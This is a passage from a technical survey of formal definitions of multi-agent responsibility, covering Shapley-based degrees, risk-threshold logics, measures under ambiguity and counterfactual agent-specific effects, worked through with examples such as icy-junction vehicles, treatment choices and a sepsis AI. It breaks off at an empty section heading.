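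A coalition's worth is the actual probability of the outcome if it includes every agent, and the lowest probability that all the agents could have achieved together if it is empty. The agents' degrees of responsibility add up to the difference between these two probabilities, which is the avoidable risk. Mu and Najib give the example of a single vehicle that is certain to be late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, its degree of responsibility is 0.8, because the remaining 0.2 was unavoidable.

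At the icy junction, suppose neither vehicle brakes. The coalitions then have these worths:

| Coalition that keeps to its strategy | What the others do | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles | (there are no others) | 1 |
| First vehicle | the second brakes | 0.6 |
| Second vehicle | the first brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither | both brake | 0.12 |

Averaging over the two orders in which the vehicles could join gives

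first vehicle: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second vehicle: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The total is 0.88, which is the certain crash minus the unavoidable 0.12.

The first vehicle has the higher degree of responsibility because its braking would have helped more. It would have reduced the crash probability by 0.8 if the second vehicle didn't brake, and by 0.48 if it did. For the second vehicle, the reductions are 0.4 and 0.08. Each vehicle's degree is the average of its two reductions. Assigning each vehicle the reduction it could have achieved alone would give 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to more than the probability of the crash.

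The highest probabilities of a safe crossing that the vehicles can guarantee are 0.8 and 0.4 alone and 0.88 together. The Shapley values for these probabilities, which measure each vehicle's share of the power to prevent a crash, are again 0.64 and 0.24. A vehicle's degree therefore equals its share of this power when neither vehicle ever brakes, but unlike that share, the degree falls if the vehicle drives more carefully.

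Better brakes lead to more responsibility, which may seem unfair. If the first vehicle's brakes were as bad as the second's, each vehicle's degree of responsibility would be 0.32, and if the first vehicle had no brakes, its degree would be 0. An owner could apparently reduce the vehicle's responsibility by neglecting its maintenance, because the model starts when the vehicles reach the junction. If the model started earlier and included the decision to service the brakes, neglect would count as part of the strategy.

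The measure also works when an outcome has more causes than necessary. In the lake case, if all three people pour, each person's degree is 1/3, as before. If each pours with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the probability of poisoning is 1/2 and each person's degree is 1/6.

Mu and Najib prove that agents who contribute equally have equal degrees and that an agent with no influence has degree 0. They also claim that the degree is sub-additive, and monotonic when one outcome includes another. The result about agents without influence removes the fault in the active degree, so in the ball game the second agent now has no responsibility for the first agent's missed catch.

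### When the vehicles sometimes brake

Now let the vehicles brake with probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, so that they fail to stop with probabilities 1 − 0.8*x*₁ and 1 − 0.4*x*₂. The worths are

*v*({1, 2}) = (1 − 0.8*x*₁)(1 − 0.4*x*₂)

*v*({1}) = 0.6 (1 − 0.8*x*₁)

*v*({2}) = 0.2 (1 − 0.4*x*₂)

*v*(∅) = 0.12.

If the first vehicle joins the coalition before the second, it adds

*v*({1}) − *v*(∅) = 0.48 (1 − *x*₁).

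If it joins after the second, it adds

*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2}) = 0.8 (1 − *x*₁)(1 − 0.4*x*₂).

Its degree is the average of the two:

*D*₁ = (1 − *x*₁)(0.64 − 0.16*x*₂).

For the second vehicle, the two contributions are 0.08 (1 − *x*₂) and 0.4 (1 − *x*₂)(1 − 0.8*x*₁), so

*D*₂ = (1 − *x*₂)(0.24 − 0.16*x*₁).

Setting both probabilities to 0 gives the earlier values of 0.64 and 0.24, and setting both to 1 gives 0 for each vehicle. In every case, the degrees add up to the crash probability minus 0.12:

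| First vehicle brakes | Second vehicle brakes | Crash probability | First vehicle's degree | Second vehicle's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| never | always | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| half the time | half the time | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| always | never | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| always | always | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

A vehicle that always brakes has a degree of responsibility of 0 whatever the other vehicle does, even though it may still crash. Otherwise, its degree also depends on the other vehicle's behaviour. If the second vehicle never brakes, its degree is 0.24 when the first never brakes either, but 0.08 when the first always brakes. The degree is lower in the latter case because the first vehicle was already likely to stop, so braking by the second would have made less difference.

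The formulas in Mu and Najib's Example 10 don't follow from their definition. They put the first vehicle's degree at 0 for all strategies and the second's at 0.2*x*₁ − 0.32*x*₁*x*₂. If neither vehicle brakes, both degrees are 0, whereas the paper's Example 3 correctly gives 0.64 and 0.24. If both always brake, the second vehicle's degree is −0.12, although degrees can't be negative. The mistake seems to be that the printed crash probability, 0.2*x*₁(1 − *x*₂), covers only crashes in which the first vehicle brakes without success and the second doesn't brake. The paper's later equilibrium calculation relies on these formulas.

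The paper has another misprint in the Shapley formula it gives when defining its logic. As printed, the formula would give every agent in a two-agent game a degree of responsibility of 0.

### The safest alternative as a baseline

At the junction, these degrees equal the Shapley-Shubik shares that Baier and colleagues would assign to the two braking probabilities if both started at 1. Always braking is each vehicle's safest strategy, whatever the other does, so letting the vehicles outside a coalition minimise the risk has the same effect as leaving their braking probabilities at 1.

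In other games, the safest strategy depends on what the other players do, and there may be no single baseline that works. Suppose one player in matching pennies chooses heads and the other chooses tails. If the baseline is that both choose heads, only the second player has departed from it, so the Shapley-Shubik scheme assigns that player full responsibility for the mismatch. If the baseline is that both choose tails, the first player is fully responsible. Mu and Najib's definition gives each player a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because either one could have matched the other's choice. If both players toss their coins, the probability of a mismatch is 1/2 and each player's degree is 1/4.

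This definition also prevents an agent from looking good by choosing a reckless baseline, since the comparison is always with the safest achievable result. That result depends on which actions the modeller includes. Suppose each vehicle could also have stayed at home, which would have made a crash impossible. Two vehicles that drive to the junction and always brake would then each have a degree of 0.06, because even the 0.12 risk was avoidable. Someone still has to decide whether it is reasonable to expect a driver to stay at home.

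The definition also assumes coordination that may be impossible. It calculates a coalition's worth by assuming that the agents outside know the coalition's strategies and choose the best joint response. In matching pennies, this means that the other player knows which side to choose, although in the actual game neither player can see the other's choice. Two agents with no way to coordinate may therefore be responsible for a risk that they could have avoided only by luck.

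### Checking limits by computer

Mu and Najib's logic, PATL-SR, also extends PATL with rewards and responsibility, but uses their Shapley-based degree. For instance, one can write that the first vehicle's degree of responsibility for a crash at the next step is at most 0.3. This is true if both vehicles brake half the time, which gives a degree of 0.28, but not if the second vehicle stops braking, which raises the first vehicle's degree to 0.32.

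The papers prove that checking a formula in either logic is in PSPACE, meaning it needs at most a polynomial amount of memory. This matches the known upper bound for rPATL, an earlier logic with probabilities and rewards but no responsibility. Neither paper proves a matching lower bound.

To calculate a degree in PATL-SR, the algorithm goes through the coalitions one at a time. Once the members of a coalition have fixed their strategies, the other agents face a Markov decision process, and finding the lowest probability of the outcome takes polynomial time. The algorithm stores only the running total, so it uses little memory, but with 30 agents it has to go through more than a billion coalitions.

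PATL+R requires a different calculation because its degrees compare the probabilities of sets of runs. The printed algorithm stores these runs in lists that may become exponentially long. Generating one run at a time and adding up the probabilities can save memory, if the horizon is not itself exponentially long.

### Strategies without memory

Both frameworks consider only outcomes with a finite horizon and agents with memoryless strategies. A memoryless strategy can be described by a fixed set of parameters, one for each action in each state, but an agent using one cannot take into account how much time is left.

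Suppose a delivery truck must reach its destination within three steps. The fast road takes one step, but half the time it is blocked and the truck ends up back at the depot. The slow road takes two steps and gets the truck there with probability 0.9. The best strategy is to try the fast road once and, if it is blocked, take the slow one. The truck is then late with probability 0.05. A memoryless strategy must choose between the roads with the same probabilities on every visit to the depot, because it can't depend on whether the truck has already tried the fast road. The lowest probability of being late it can achieve is about 0.097.

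This difference affects responsibility as well as performance. A truck that always takes the slow road is late with probability 0.1. It could have avoided only about 0.003 of that risk by using the best memoryless strategy, but half of it by using the best strategy overall.

Mu and Najib's definition uses the memoryless comparison, but their algorithm may not. They calculate the lowest risk with standard methods for Markov decision processes, including value iteration, which works backwards from the horizon and can choose a different action for each number of remaining steps. For the truck, this would give 0.05 instead of 0.097, so the definition and the algorithm can give different values for the same agent's responsibility.

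One solution is to add the number of remaining steps to the state. A memoryless strategy can then depend on the time left, but the model grows in proportion to the horizon. Mu and Najib leave strategies with more general memory to future work, because their parametric model can't represent them.

Unlimited memory would create a more serious problem if the agents could see only part of the state. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that checking PATL formulas is then undecidable, so no algorithm can always give the right answer, and sets a fixed limit on memory for this reason. The two responsibility frameworks avoid this problem by assuming that every agent sees the complete state, which at the junction includes the other vehicle's position.

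## Can an agent be responsible for a risk that does not lead to harm?

Many legal systems punish people for creating a danger, such as by drink-driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it, even if nobody comes to harm. Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility can also be positive without a crash, but calculating it requires knowing every agent's strategy. Other researchers ask more directly whether an agent's choice was too risky, and some of their definitions don't require predicting what other agents will do.

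### Where the usual conditions fail

*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina et al., 2026) lists three conditions that most definitions of group responsibility share. The outcome must occur, the group must have been able to prevent it, and no smaller part of the group could have done so. If the agents have limited information, they must also have known which action would prevent the outcome, just as opening a safe requires knowing the password, not only that one exists.

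Two examples show where these conditions fail. In the first, an artificial health adviser chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Treatment A reduces this to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so the second condition fails. The adviser is therefore not responsible for the death, even if it prescribed A when C was available.

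In the second example, a self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Accelerating would raise the risk to 0.005%, and stopping at a parking lot would reduce it to zero. The car can therefore prevent an accident for certain, but whether it is responsible depends on luck. If two cars accelerate and only one crashes, only that one is responsible. A car that keeps its current speed is also responsible if it crashes.

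### Three ways to take too much risk

Gladyshev and colleagues label each state with the probability that the last choice would lead to the outcome. After treatment B, this probability is 30% whether the patient survives or dies, so the adviser's responsibility is the same in both cases.

Let *R* be this probability and *R*₀ the risk before the choice, which is 60% for the patient and 0.001% for the car. A group can guarantee a certain level of risk if it has a joint action that keeps the risk at that level whatever the others do, and every member knows this. The definitions are then:

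| Responsibility for | A group has it if |
|---|---|
| not choosing the safest option | for some number *r*, *R* is at least *r*, and the group is a minimal one that could have guaranteed a risk below *r* |
| increasing the risk | *R* is above *R*₀, and the group is a minimal one that could have guaranteed a risk of at most *R*₀ |
| exceeding a threshold α | *R* is above α, and the group is a minimal one that could have guaranteed a risk of at most α |

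For a single agent, the first definition just means that it knew of a safer action and didn't take it.

The threshold definition is the oldest of the three. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues illustrate it in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (2023) with Alice, who can go home from a party by taxi, with a 1% risk of an accident, or drive drunk, with a 5% risk. If the threshold is 2%, she is responsible for driving drunk even if she gets home safely, but not for taking the taxi even if it crashes. They later developed this definition in *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* (2025).

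The next table shows when each choice in the two examples makes the agent responsible:

| Choice | Usual conditions | Not the safest option | Increasing the risk | Exceeding a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A (55%) | never | yes | no | if the threshold is at least 10% and below 55% |
| Treatment B (30%) | never | yes | no | if the threshold is at least 10% and below 30% |
| Treatment C (10%) | never | no | no | never |
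| Keep speed (0.001%) | after an accident | yes | no | if the threshold is below 0.001% |
| Accelerate (0.005%) | after an accident | yes | yes | if the threshold is below 0.005% |
| Stop (0%) | never | no | no | never |

Each definition gives an implausible answer in one case. Requiring the safest option seems right for the adviser, but it would forbid driving, because stopping is always safer and the model includes the accident but not the reason for the journey. The rule against increasing the risk allows the car to drive on, but it also allows the adviser to prescribe A, which is barely better than no treatment.

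The threshold can fit both examples, but someone has to choose it, and Gladyshev and colleagues point out that endangerment laws usually don't specify a probability. A stricter threshold can also remove responsibility. An adviser who prescribes A is responsible if the threshold is 20% but not if it is 5%, because no treatment would have met the 5% threshold.

Gladyshev and colleagues also suggest tolerating some risk above that of the safest option. With a tolerance of 0.001 percentage points, the car could keep its speed but not accelerate. They think different settings need different definitions, and they regard the logic that can express all of these definitions as their main contribution.

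Suppose the first vehicle at the icy junction brakes and the second doesn't, so that the crash probability is 0.2. The second vehicle could have reduced it to 0.12 by braking, but on its own it can only guarantee a probability of at most 0.6. Under the first definition, which requires a guarantee, neither vehicle is responsible alone, but the two are responsible as a group, even though the first did all it could. Mu and Najib's shares of the avoidable risk, 0 for the first vehicle and 0.08 for the second, seem fairer.

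### Checking responsibility by computer

The logic combines operators for probability, knowledge, the effects of actions and the previous step. For a single agent, exceeding a threshold α for an outcome φ becomes

Pr(φ) > α ∧ Y ∃δ K[δ] (Pr(φ) ≤ α).

In words, the risk is above α, and one step earlier (Y) there was an action δ that the agent knew (K) would bring the risk to at most α.

Gladyshev and colleagues prove that their axioms for this logic are complete, meaning that every formula true in all models of this kind can be derived from them. The logic is also decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is true in some model. Checking a formula in a given model takes time proportional to the product of the model's size and the formula's length. The earlier threshold logic has similar properties.

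These results are less favourable than they sound for large groups or long runs. The formula can grow exponentially with the size of the group because it has to list every smaller group. The model can grow exponentially with the number of steps because it is a tree, in which each state has at most one predecessor.

Comparing the risk at two moments is difficult in most probability logics. Gladyshev and colleagues solve this by allowing only a finite list of probabilities, which a formula can cover one by one. They compare this to medicine leaflets that describe side effects as affecting "fewer than 1 in 1000" people.

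The definitions refer back only one step. Repeating the Y operator extends them to any fixed number of steps, but the logic cannot express "at some time in the past". This limitation matters most for increases in risk. Once a car has accelerated, it can stay at the higher speed without being responsible for any further increase, so limiting the total increase would require adding up the increases over many steps.

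### Uncertainty without probabilities

In these definitions, every combination of the agents' choices has a known risk. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, also allow for *ambiguity*, where the agent knows what might happen but has no grounds for assigning probabilities. They are motivated by climate change, where models may give different predictions and nobody can say how likely each is to be right.

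The model is a game tree with separate branching points for chance and for ambiguity. It treats other agents' choices as ambiguous too, so that an agent can't excuse itself by saying that it expected the others to behave well. A *scenario* specifies everything that isn't assigned a probability, including the other agents' choices. Once the agent's strategy and the scenario are fixed, each outcome has a definite probability.

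Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, study three measures of how much responsibility an action brings. The first is the increase in *guaranteed likelihood*, the probability that would remain even with the best strategy and the luckiest scenario. If ℓ(*v*, σ, ζ) is the probability of the outcome from point *v* under strategy σ and scenario ζ, the guaranteed likelihood is

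γ(*v*) = min over σ and ζ of ℓ(*v*, σ, ζ),

and an action that leads from *v* to *w* has the value γ(*w*) − γ(*v*).

The second measure is the *risk taken*. For each scenario, let ω(*v*, ζ) be the lowest probability that the agent can still achieve. The risk taken is the largest amount by which the action raises it in any scenario:

max over ζ of [ω(*w*, ζ) − ω(*v*, ζ)].

The third measure, *negligence*, is the risk taken minus the smallest risk that any available action would have taken.

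If there is only one agent and every probability is known, there is just one scenario, and all the measures equal the risk after the action minus the lowest risk the agent could have achieved. The values are 0.45 for treatment A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so they show how far each choice is from the safest option. An action can have a positive value even if no harm occurs. Heitzig and Hiller imagine someone finishing an ice cream before rescuing a drowning stranger. If the stranger has a 70% chance of holding on that long, the delay has a value of 0.3, even if the rescue succeeds.

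### A deer on the road

The measures can disagree when there is ambiguity. In an example from Hiller and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle approaches a deer. It can try to evade the deer, which works with a known probability, or keep going, which leads to a crash only if the deer doesn't move. The probability that the deer moves is unknown.

Suppose evading works 40% of the time. The crash probabilities are:

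| | Deer moves | Deer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle evades | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle keeps going | 0 | 1 |

Before the choice, the guaranteed likelihood is 0, because the vehicle could continue and the deer could move. Evading raises it to 0.6, while continuing leaves it at 0.

The risk taken by an action is the largest amount by which it is worse than the best action in any column. Evading is worse by 0.6 if the deer moves and is the best action if the deer stays, so its risk is 0.6. Keeping going is the best action if the deer moves and is worse by 0.4 if the deer stays, so its risk is 0.4. Subtracting the smaller risk from both gives a negligence of 0.2 for evading and 0 for keeping going.

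Heitzig and Hiller also consider a *minimax* measure, based on how much an action raises the lowest worst-case probability that the agent can achieve. The table includes it, along with the results if evading worked 80% of the time:

| Measure | Evade (works 40%) | Keep going | Evade (works 80%) | Keep going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed likelihood | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Minimax | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
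| Risk taken | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Negligence | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first measure is too optimistic. Even if evading nearly always worked, a vehicle could avoid all responsibility by driving at the deer and hoping it moves. The minimax measure is too pessimistic, because it favours evading even if this works only once in a hundred attempts. The other two measures take both possibilities into account, and the action they favour depends on how well evading works.

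For most of their measures, Heitzig and Hiller define an agent's forward responsibility as the highest value of the measure that any available action could bring. If the vehicle has a 40% chance of evading successfully, its forward responsibility is 0.6 for guaranteed likelihood and 0.2 for negligence. Unlike Baier and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require the agent to be able to prevent the outcome for certain.

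### Axioms that conflict

Hiller and colleagues compare the measures using axioms. These are the ones that separate them:

| Axiom | Guaranteed likelihood | Risk taken | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action has the same value in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. | no | yes | yes |
| If one action is certain to avoid the outcome and all others are certain to cause it, the safe action has value 0. | yes | no | yes |
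| If one action is certain to cause the outcome and all others are certain to avoid it, the harmful action has value 1. | yes | yes | no |
| If an avoidable outcome occurs without any chance or ambiguity, some group is responsible. | yes | yes | no |
| Every group has a strategy that is certain to avoid responsibility. | yes | no | yes |

No measure can satisfy the first three axioms together. To prove this, Hiller and colleagues use a coordination game, in which both players want their choices to match. Two vehicles meet on a street and crash unless both swerve to their left or both to their right. One moves slightly later but cannot see what the other has done. If the first has swerved left, the second and third axioms give the later vehicle a value of 0 for left and 1 for right. If the first has swerved right, the values are reversed. But the later vehicle cannot tell these situations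 apart, so the first axiom requires left to have the same value in both.

Each measure violates a different axiom. Under guaranteed likelihood, the later vehicle is fully responsible for a crash and the earlier one is not responsible at all. Under risk taken, both are fully responsible even if they pass each other safely. Under negligence, neither is responsible, even if they crash.

The first axiom seems the hardest to give up. Heitzig and Hiller describe someone who shoots at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. If the gun is empty, the increase in guaranteed likelihood is 0, but the risk taken is 1. They argue that responsibility shouldn't depend on such luck. But if we keep both this axiom and the third, some agents cannot avoid responsibility, because both directions in the street example then have value 1.

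Hiller and colleagues state that the first and last two axioms also conflict. The conflict seems to depend on treating left and right alike. If a measure assigned responsibility only to vehicles that swerve left, at least one vehicle would be responsible for every crash, and each vehicle could avoid responsibility by swerving right.

Measuring responsibility by negligence also gives agents a reason to stay ignorant. In a simplified climate example, humanity can heat the Earth or not, but doesn't know whether the danger is global warming or an approaching ice age. Either choice could be the wrong one, so both take a risk of 1 and neither is negligent. Humanity's forward responsibility is 0. If it learned that the danger was warming, its forward responsibility would rise to 1. Heitzig and Hiller propose an axiom that more ambiguity must never lower forward responsibility. Of their four measures,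 only the one based on risk taken satisfies it. Its forward version is the largest difference that the agent's strategies could make in any single scenario. In the climate example, this is 1 whether or not humanity knows that the danger is warming.

### Choosing without a forecast

An agent can calculate the risk taken without predicting what the others will do. At the icy junction, the risk taken by not braking is 0.8 for the first vehicle and 0.4 for the second, whether or not the other brakes. The risk taken by braking is 0 for both. Mu and Najib's degrees, by contrast, change with the other vehicle's strategy.

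However, the values can be very high for large groups, because they are not shares of a total. In an 11–0 election between a good and a bad candidate, each person who voted for the bad one has a value of 1, because that vote might have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1/6. Heitzig and Hiller accept this and say they would rather assign too much responsibility than leave gaps. But with more than two candidates, a single voter in a large electorate has a value of 1 however they vote, whereas under negligence the same voter always has a value of 0.

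For a single decision, the risk taken is a probabilistic version of Parker's worst-case regret, and an action without negligence minimises that regret. The risk measure therefore shares the weakness of giving improbable scenarios full weight. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between braking and swerving onto the verge, braking fails one time in five. If the modeller treats a pedestrian's decision to stand on the verge as ambiguous, the risk taken is 0.8 for swerving and 0.2 for braking, so braking looks better. If the modeller instead assigns a probability of one in a million to the pedestrian's presence, the risk taken by swerving falls to zero, and swerving is clearly the better choice.

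## What happens to responsibility when an agent acts through other agents?

An action often does harm only because another agent responds to it. Suppose agent 1 can keep a tool or hand it to agent 2, who can use it properly or misuse it. Harm occurs only if agent 1 hands over the tool and agent 2 misuses it.

If this happens, agent 1 isn't actively responsible under Parker and colleagues' definitions, because handing over the tool didn't guarantee the harm, as agent 2 could still have refrained. But agent 1 is passively responsible, since keeping the tool would have prevented the harm. It is also contributively responsible, since the two agents' actions together guaranteed the harm and agent 2's action alone did not. The same is true of agent 2. Agent 1 can work this out in advance, so it anticipates both kinds of responsibility if it plans to hand over the tool.

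Agent 1 is not actively responsible even if agent 2 has misused every tool it has received, because the definition covers everything agent 2 could do, however unlikely. The answer changes if the modeller treats agent 2 as a random part of the environment with a fixed rate of misuse. If that rate is 100%, handing over the tool guarantees the harm, so agent 1 is actively responsible.

### Another player or a known risk

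Suppose the rate of misuse is 30% and agent 1 hands over the tool. If agent 2 is a player, its strategy is to misuse the tool with probability 0.3. Mu and Najib's Shapley-based degree then depends on these probabilities:

| Who keeps to their strategy | What the others do | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | (there are no others) | 0.3 |
| Agent 1 | agent 2 refrains | 0 |
| Agent 2 | agent 1 keeps the tool | 0 |
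| Neither | both avoid the harm | 0 |

Agent 1's degree of responsibility is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0.3 − 0) = 0.15, and so is agent 2's. If agent 2 is instead modeled as chance, agent 1 is the only agent and bears the whole avoidable risk of 0.3.

Treating agent 2 as a player rather than as chance always halves agent 1's degree of responsibility if agent 2 could have prevented the harm for certain. If the tool is dangerous in itself, the degree falls by less than half. For example, if proper use also causes harm 10% of the time, the total risk is 0.37, and agent 1's degree is 0.37 with agent 2 as chance and 0.235 with agent 2 as a player.

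Agent 1's degree of responsibility falls if agent 2 has other ways to get a tool. Suppose that when agent 1 keeps the tool and agent 2 wants to do harm, agent 2 finds another tool half the time. Agent 1's degree is then 0.075 if agent 2 is treated as a player and 0.15 if agent 2 is treated as chance.

Other measures respond differently to the same modelling choice. In the original example, agent 1's values for handing over the tool are:

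| Measure | Agent 2 as a player | Agent 2 as chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forward responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-based degree | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Risk taken | 1 | 0.3 |
| Increase in guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 0.3 |

The last two measures come from Heitzig and Hiller, who assign no probabilities to other agents' choices. The risk taken depends on the worst thing agent 2 could do, and the guaranteed likelihood depends on the best. Treating agent 2 as a player therefore raises agent 1's responsibility when measured by risk taken, but removes it when measured by guaranteed likelihood.

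In practice, agent 2's rate of misuse may be uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who study blame for a team's expected performance, propose a condition called Blackstone consistency, under which an agent should not receive more blame just because nobody knows the agents' exact strategies. If the rate of misuse could be anything from 10% to 50%, agent 1's Shapley-based degree as one of two players is between 0.05 and 0.25, and the condition would allow at most 0.05. This protects agent 1 from unfair blame after the event, but it would be a lenient standard for deciding whether to hand over the tool.

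### Effects that pass through other agents

None of these numbers measures how much of an action's effect depends on other agents' responses. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this question in multi-agent Markov decision processes. In its main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override each recommendation. If the treatment fails, a different recommendation might have saved the patient, but possibly only because the clinician would have overridden it.

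To measure the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI makes its original recommendation, but the clinician acts as in version 1. The AI's later actions are the same as in version 2.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the probability of the outcome in version 3 minus its probability in version 2. The same definition applies to any group of agents.

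In the tool example, suppose agent 2 has misused the tool, and the alternative is that agent 1 keeps it. In version 3, agent 2 has the tool but behaves as if it had never received it, so the probability of harm falls from 1 to 0. This drop is the full effect of agent 1's decision.

These comparisons require more than the probabilities in a Markov decision process. If half of all patients recover under each of two treatments, the data don't show whether the same patients would recover under both. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume *noise monotonicity*. They represent luck at each step by a hidden number and put the possible results in a fixed order. A higher number must never lead to a lower result, whatever the state and the agents' actions. With this assumption, the observed probabilities determine the agent-specific effects.

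They tested the method on a sepsis simulator, varying how much the clinician trusted the AI. From failed treatments, they selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even at a trust level of 0.6, where 1 means complete trust, almost 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust increased and reached zero when the clinician followed every recommendation. An older method, path-specific effects, gave a positive value even then, which makes little sense for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

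The estimates can be sensitive to the assumed order of results. The researchers tested this in a second environment, where six agents try to spread out evenly across a graph and the true causal model was known. Assuming the wrong order could lead to large errors, while small errors in the agents' estimated strategies had little effect on the estimates. The researchers didn't know the correct order for the sepsis simulator, although five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar patterns.

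### Dividing an effect between agents and the environment

An action can also affect the outcome by changing the environment directly. The tool example shows that the effect through agents and the effect through the environment can't simply be added. The effect through agents is −1, because the harm disappears if agent 2 acts as though it had no tool. The effect through the environment, measured by removing the tool and leaving agent 2's actions unchanged, is also −1, because agent 2 then tries to misuse a tool it doesn't have. The sum is −2, but a probability can't fall by more than 1.

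Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this double counting. They prove that

total effect = effect through all agents − reverse effect through states.

To compute the reverse effect, we start from the alternative run, in which agent 1 keeps the tool. We restore agent 1's original action but leave everyone's later actions as they were in that run. Agent 2 now has the tool but doesn't use it, so there is still no harm and the reverse effect is 0. The total is −1 − 0 = −1, as it should be.

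In one simulated sepsis case, a different decision by the clinician would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. About 37.4 of those 82 percentage points came through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 44.6 through changes in the patient's state. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the effect of the later actions between the two agents. It divides the rest among the patient's later states, according to how much each state reduces the uncertainty about the effect.

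Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this could refine judgements of blame. If the clinician couldn't have been expected to predict the AI's responses, one could subtract the part of the effect that passed through the AI. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. By the same reasoning, agent 1 would receive no blame if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse, and all of it if it should have. The decomposition alone doesn't determine which is right, because it doesn't include what agent 1 should have known.

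A second test used a grid world in which a language model planner told two trained actors which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one actor pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was told to fetch. The planner changed its next instruction in response, but its share of the effect through agents was zero, and the actor that picked up the green object received all of it. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through that actor's response.

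An intermediary that only gives instructions always gets a share of zero, because the method holds the other agents' actions fixed even when the instruction changes. Suppose agent 1 gives a harmful order, agent 2 passes it on and agent 3 carries it out. The method attributes the entire effect of agent 1's order to agent 3's response and none to agent 2's, even though agent 3 would not have received the order without agent 2. Mu and Najib's definition fixes strategies rather than actions, so agent 3 obeys orders but does nothing if no order arrives. Each of the three agents then has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

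### Finding the actions that caused an outcome

One must choose an action before measuring its effect. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) instead search a whole run for the actions that caused its outcome. They study processes in which each agent acts on its own incomplete observations. An agent's *information state* contains whatever it uses to make a decision.

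Their method looks for a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have led to a different outcome. An action in this set belongs to the *cause* if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it, despite the other changes. Otherwise it belongs to the *contingency*, the changes that must accompany a change in the cause.

The new definition prevents some odd results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. Under the new definition, only the assassin's action is a cause, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. Similarly, if agent 2 would misuse any tool, agent 1's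 choice between handing over a hammer and a saw is not a cause of the harm.

If agent 1 could have kept both tools, the handover and the misuse are each a cause, because changing either one would have changed the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. For each cause and its contingency, they divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. The agent's degree is the highest result, so both agents have degree 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a family of weighted averages over all the causes, and with equal weights each agent has degree 1/2.

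Chockler and Halpern's approach can assign an agent a lower degree of responsibility because the agent is persistent. Suppose agent 1 handed over the tool, but would have handed it over an hour later if it had kept it at first. Preventing the harm by changing agent 1's behaviour then requires two changes. The second counts only as a contingency, so agent 1's degree falls from 1 to 1/2. The new family removes this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the total.

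The researchers tested the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel in which a team of two agents plays against two opponents. In games where the agents made 12 moves in total, Halpern's definition wrongly counted at least two of those moves as part of a cause in half the runs. Correcting such mistakes changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the formula used to calculate them.

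Searching through every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly tries promising branches of a tree. Each branch replaces one agent's action at a chosen time with an alternative, then either stops or adds another change. If a set of changes leads to a different outcome, the algorithm can skip larger sets that contain it. It favours branches that could increase an agent's degree of responsibility or that bring the team closer to winning.

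The algorithm was tested on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, considering at most four changes at a time. In ten-card Euchre, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated moves, whereas an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. In 13-card Goofspiel, it matched the best available lower bounds in 96% of runs.

These results assume that the algorithm knows all the random factors in the game, so it can predict what would have happened after each change. When it had to infer these factors, the largest error in any agent's degree of responsibility was at most 0.25 in more than three quarters of runs. More computing time can't eliminate these errors, because a single run may not contain enough information to determine what would have happened otherwise.

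### Agents that create other agents

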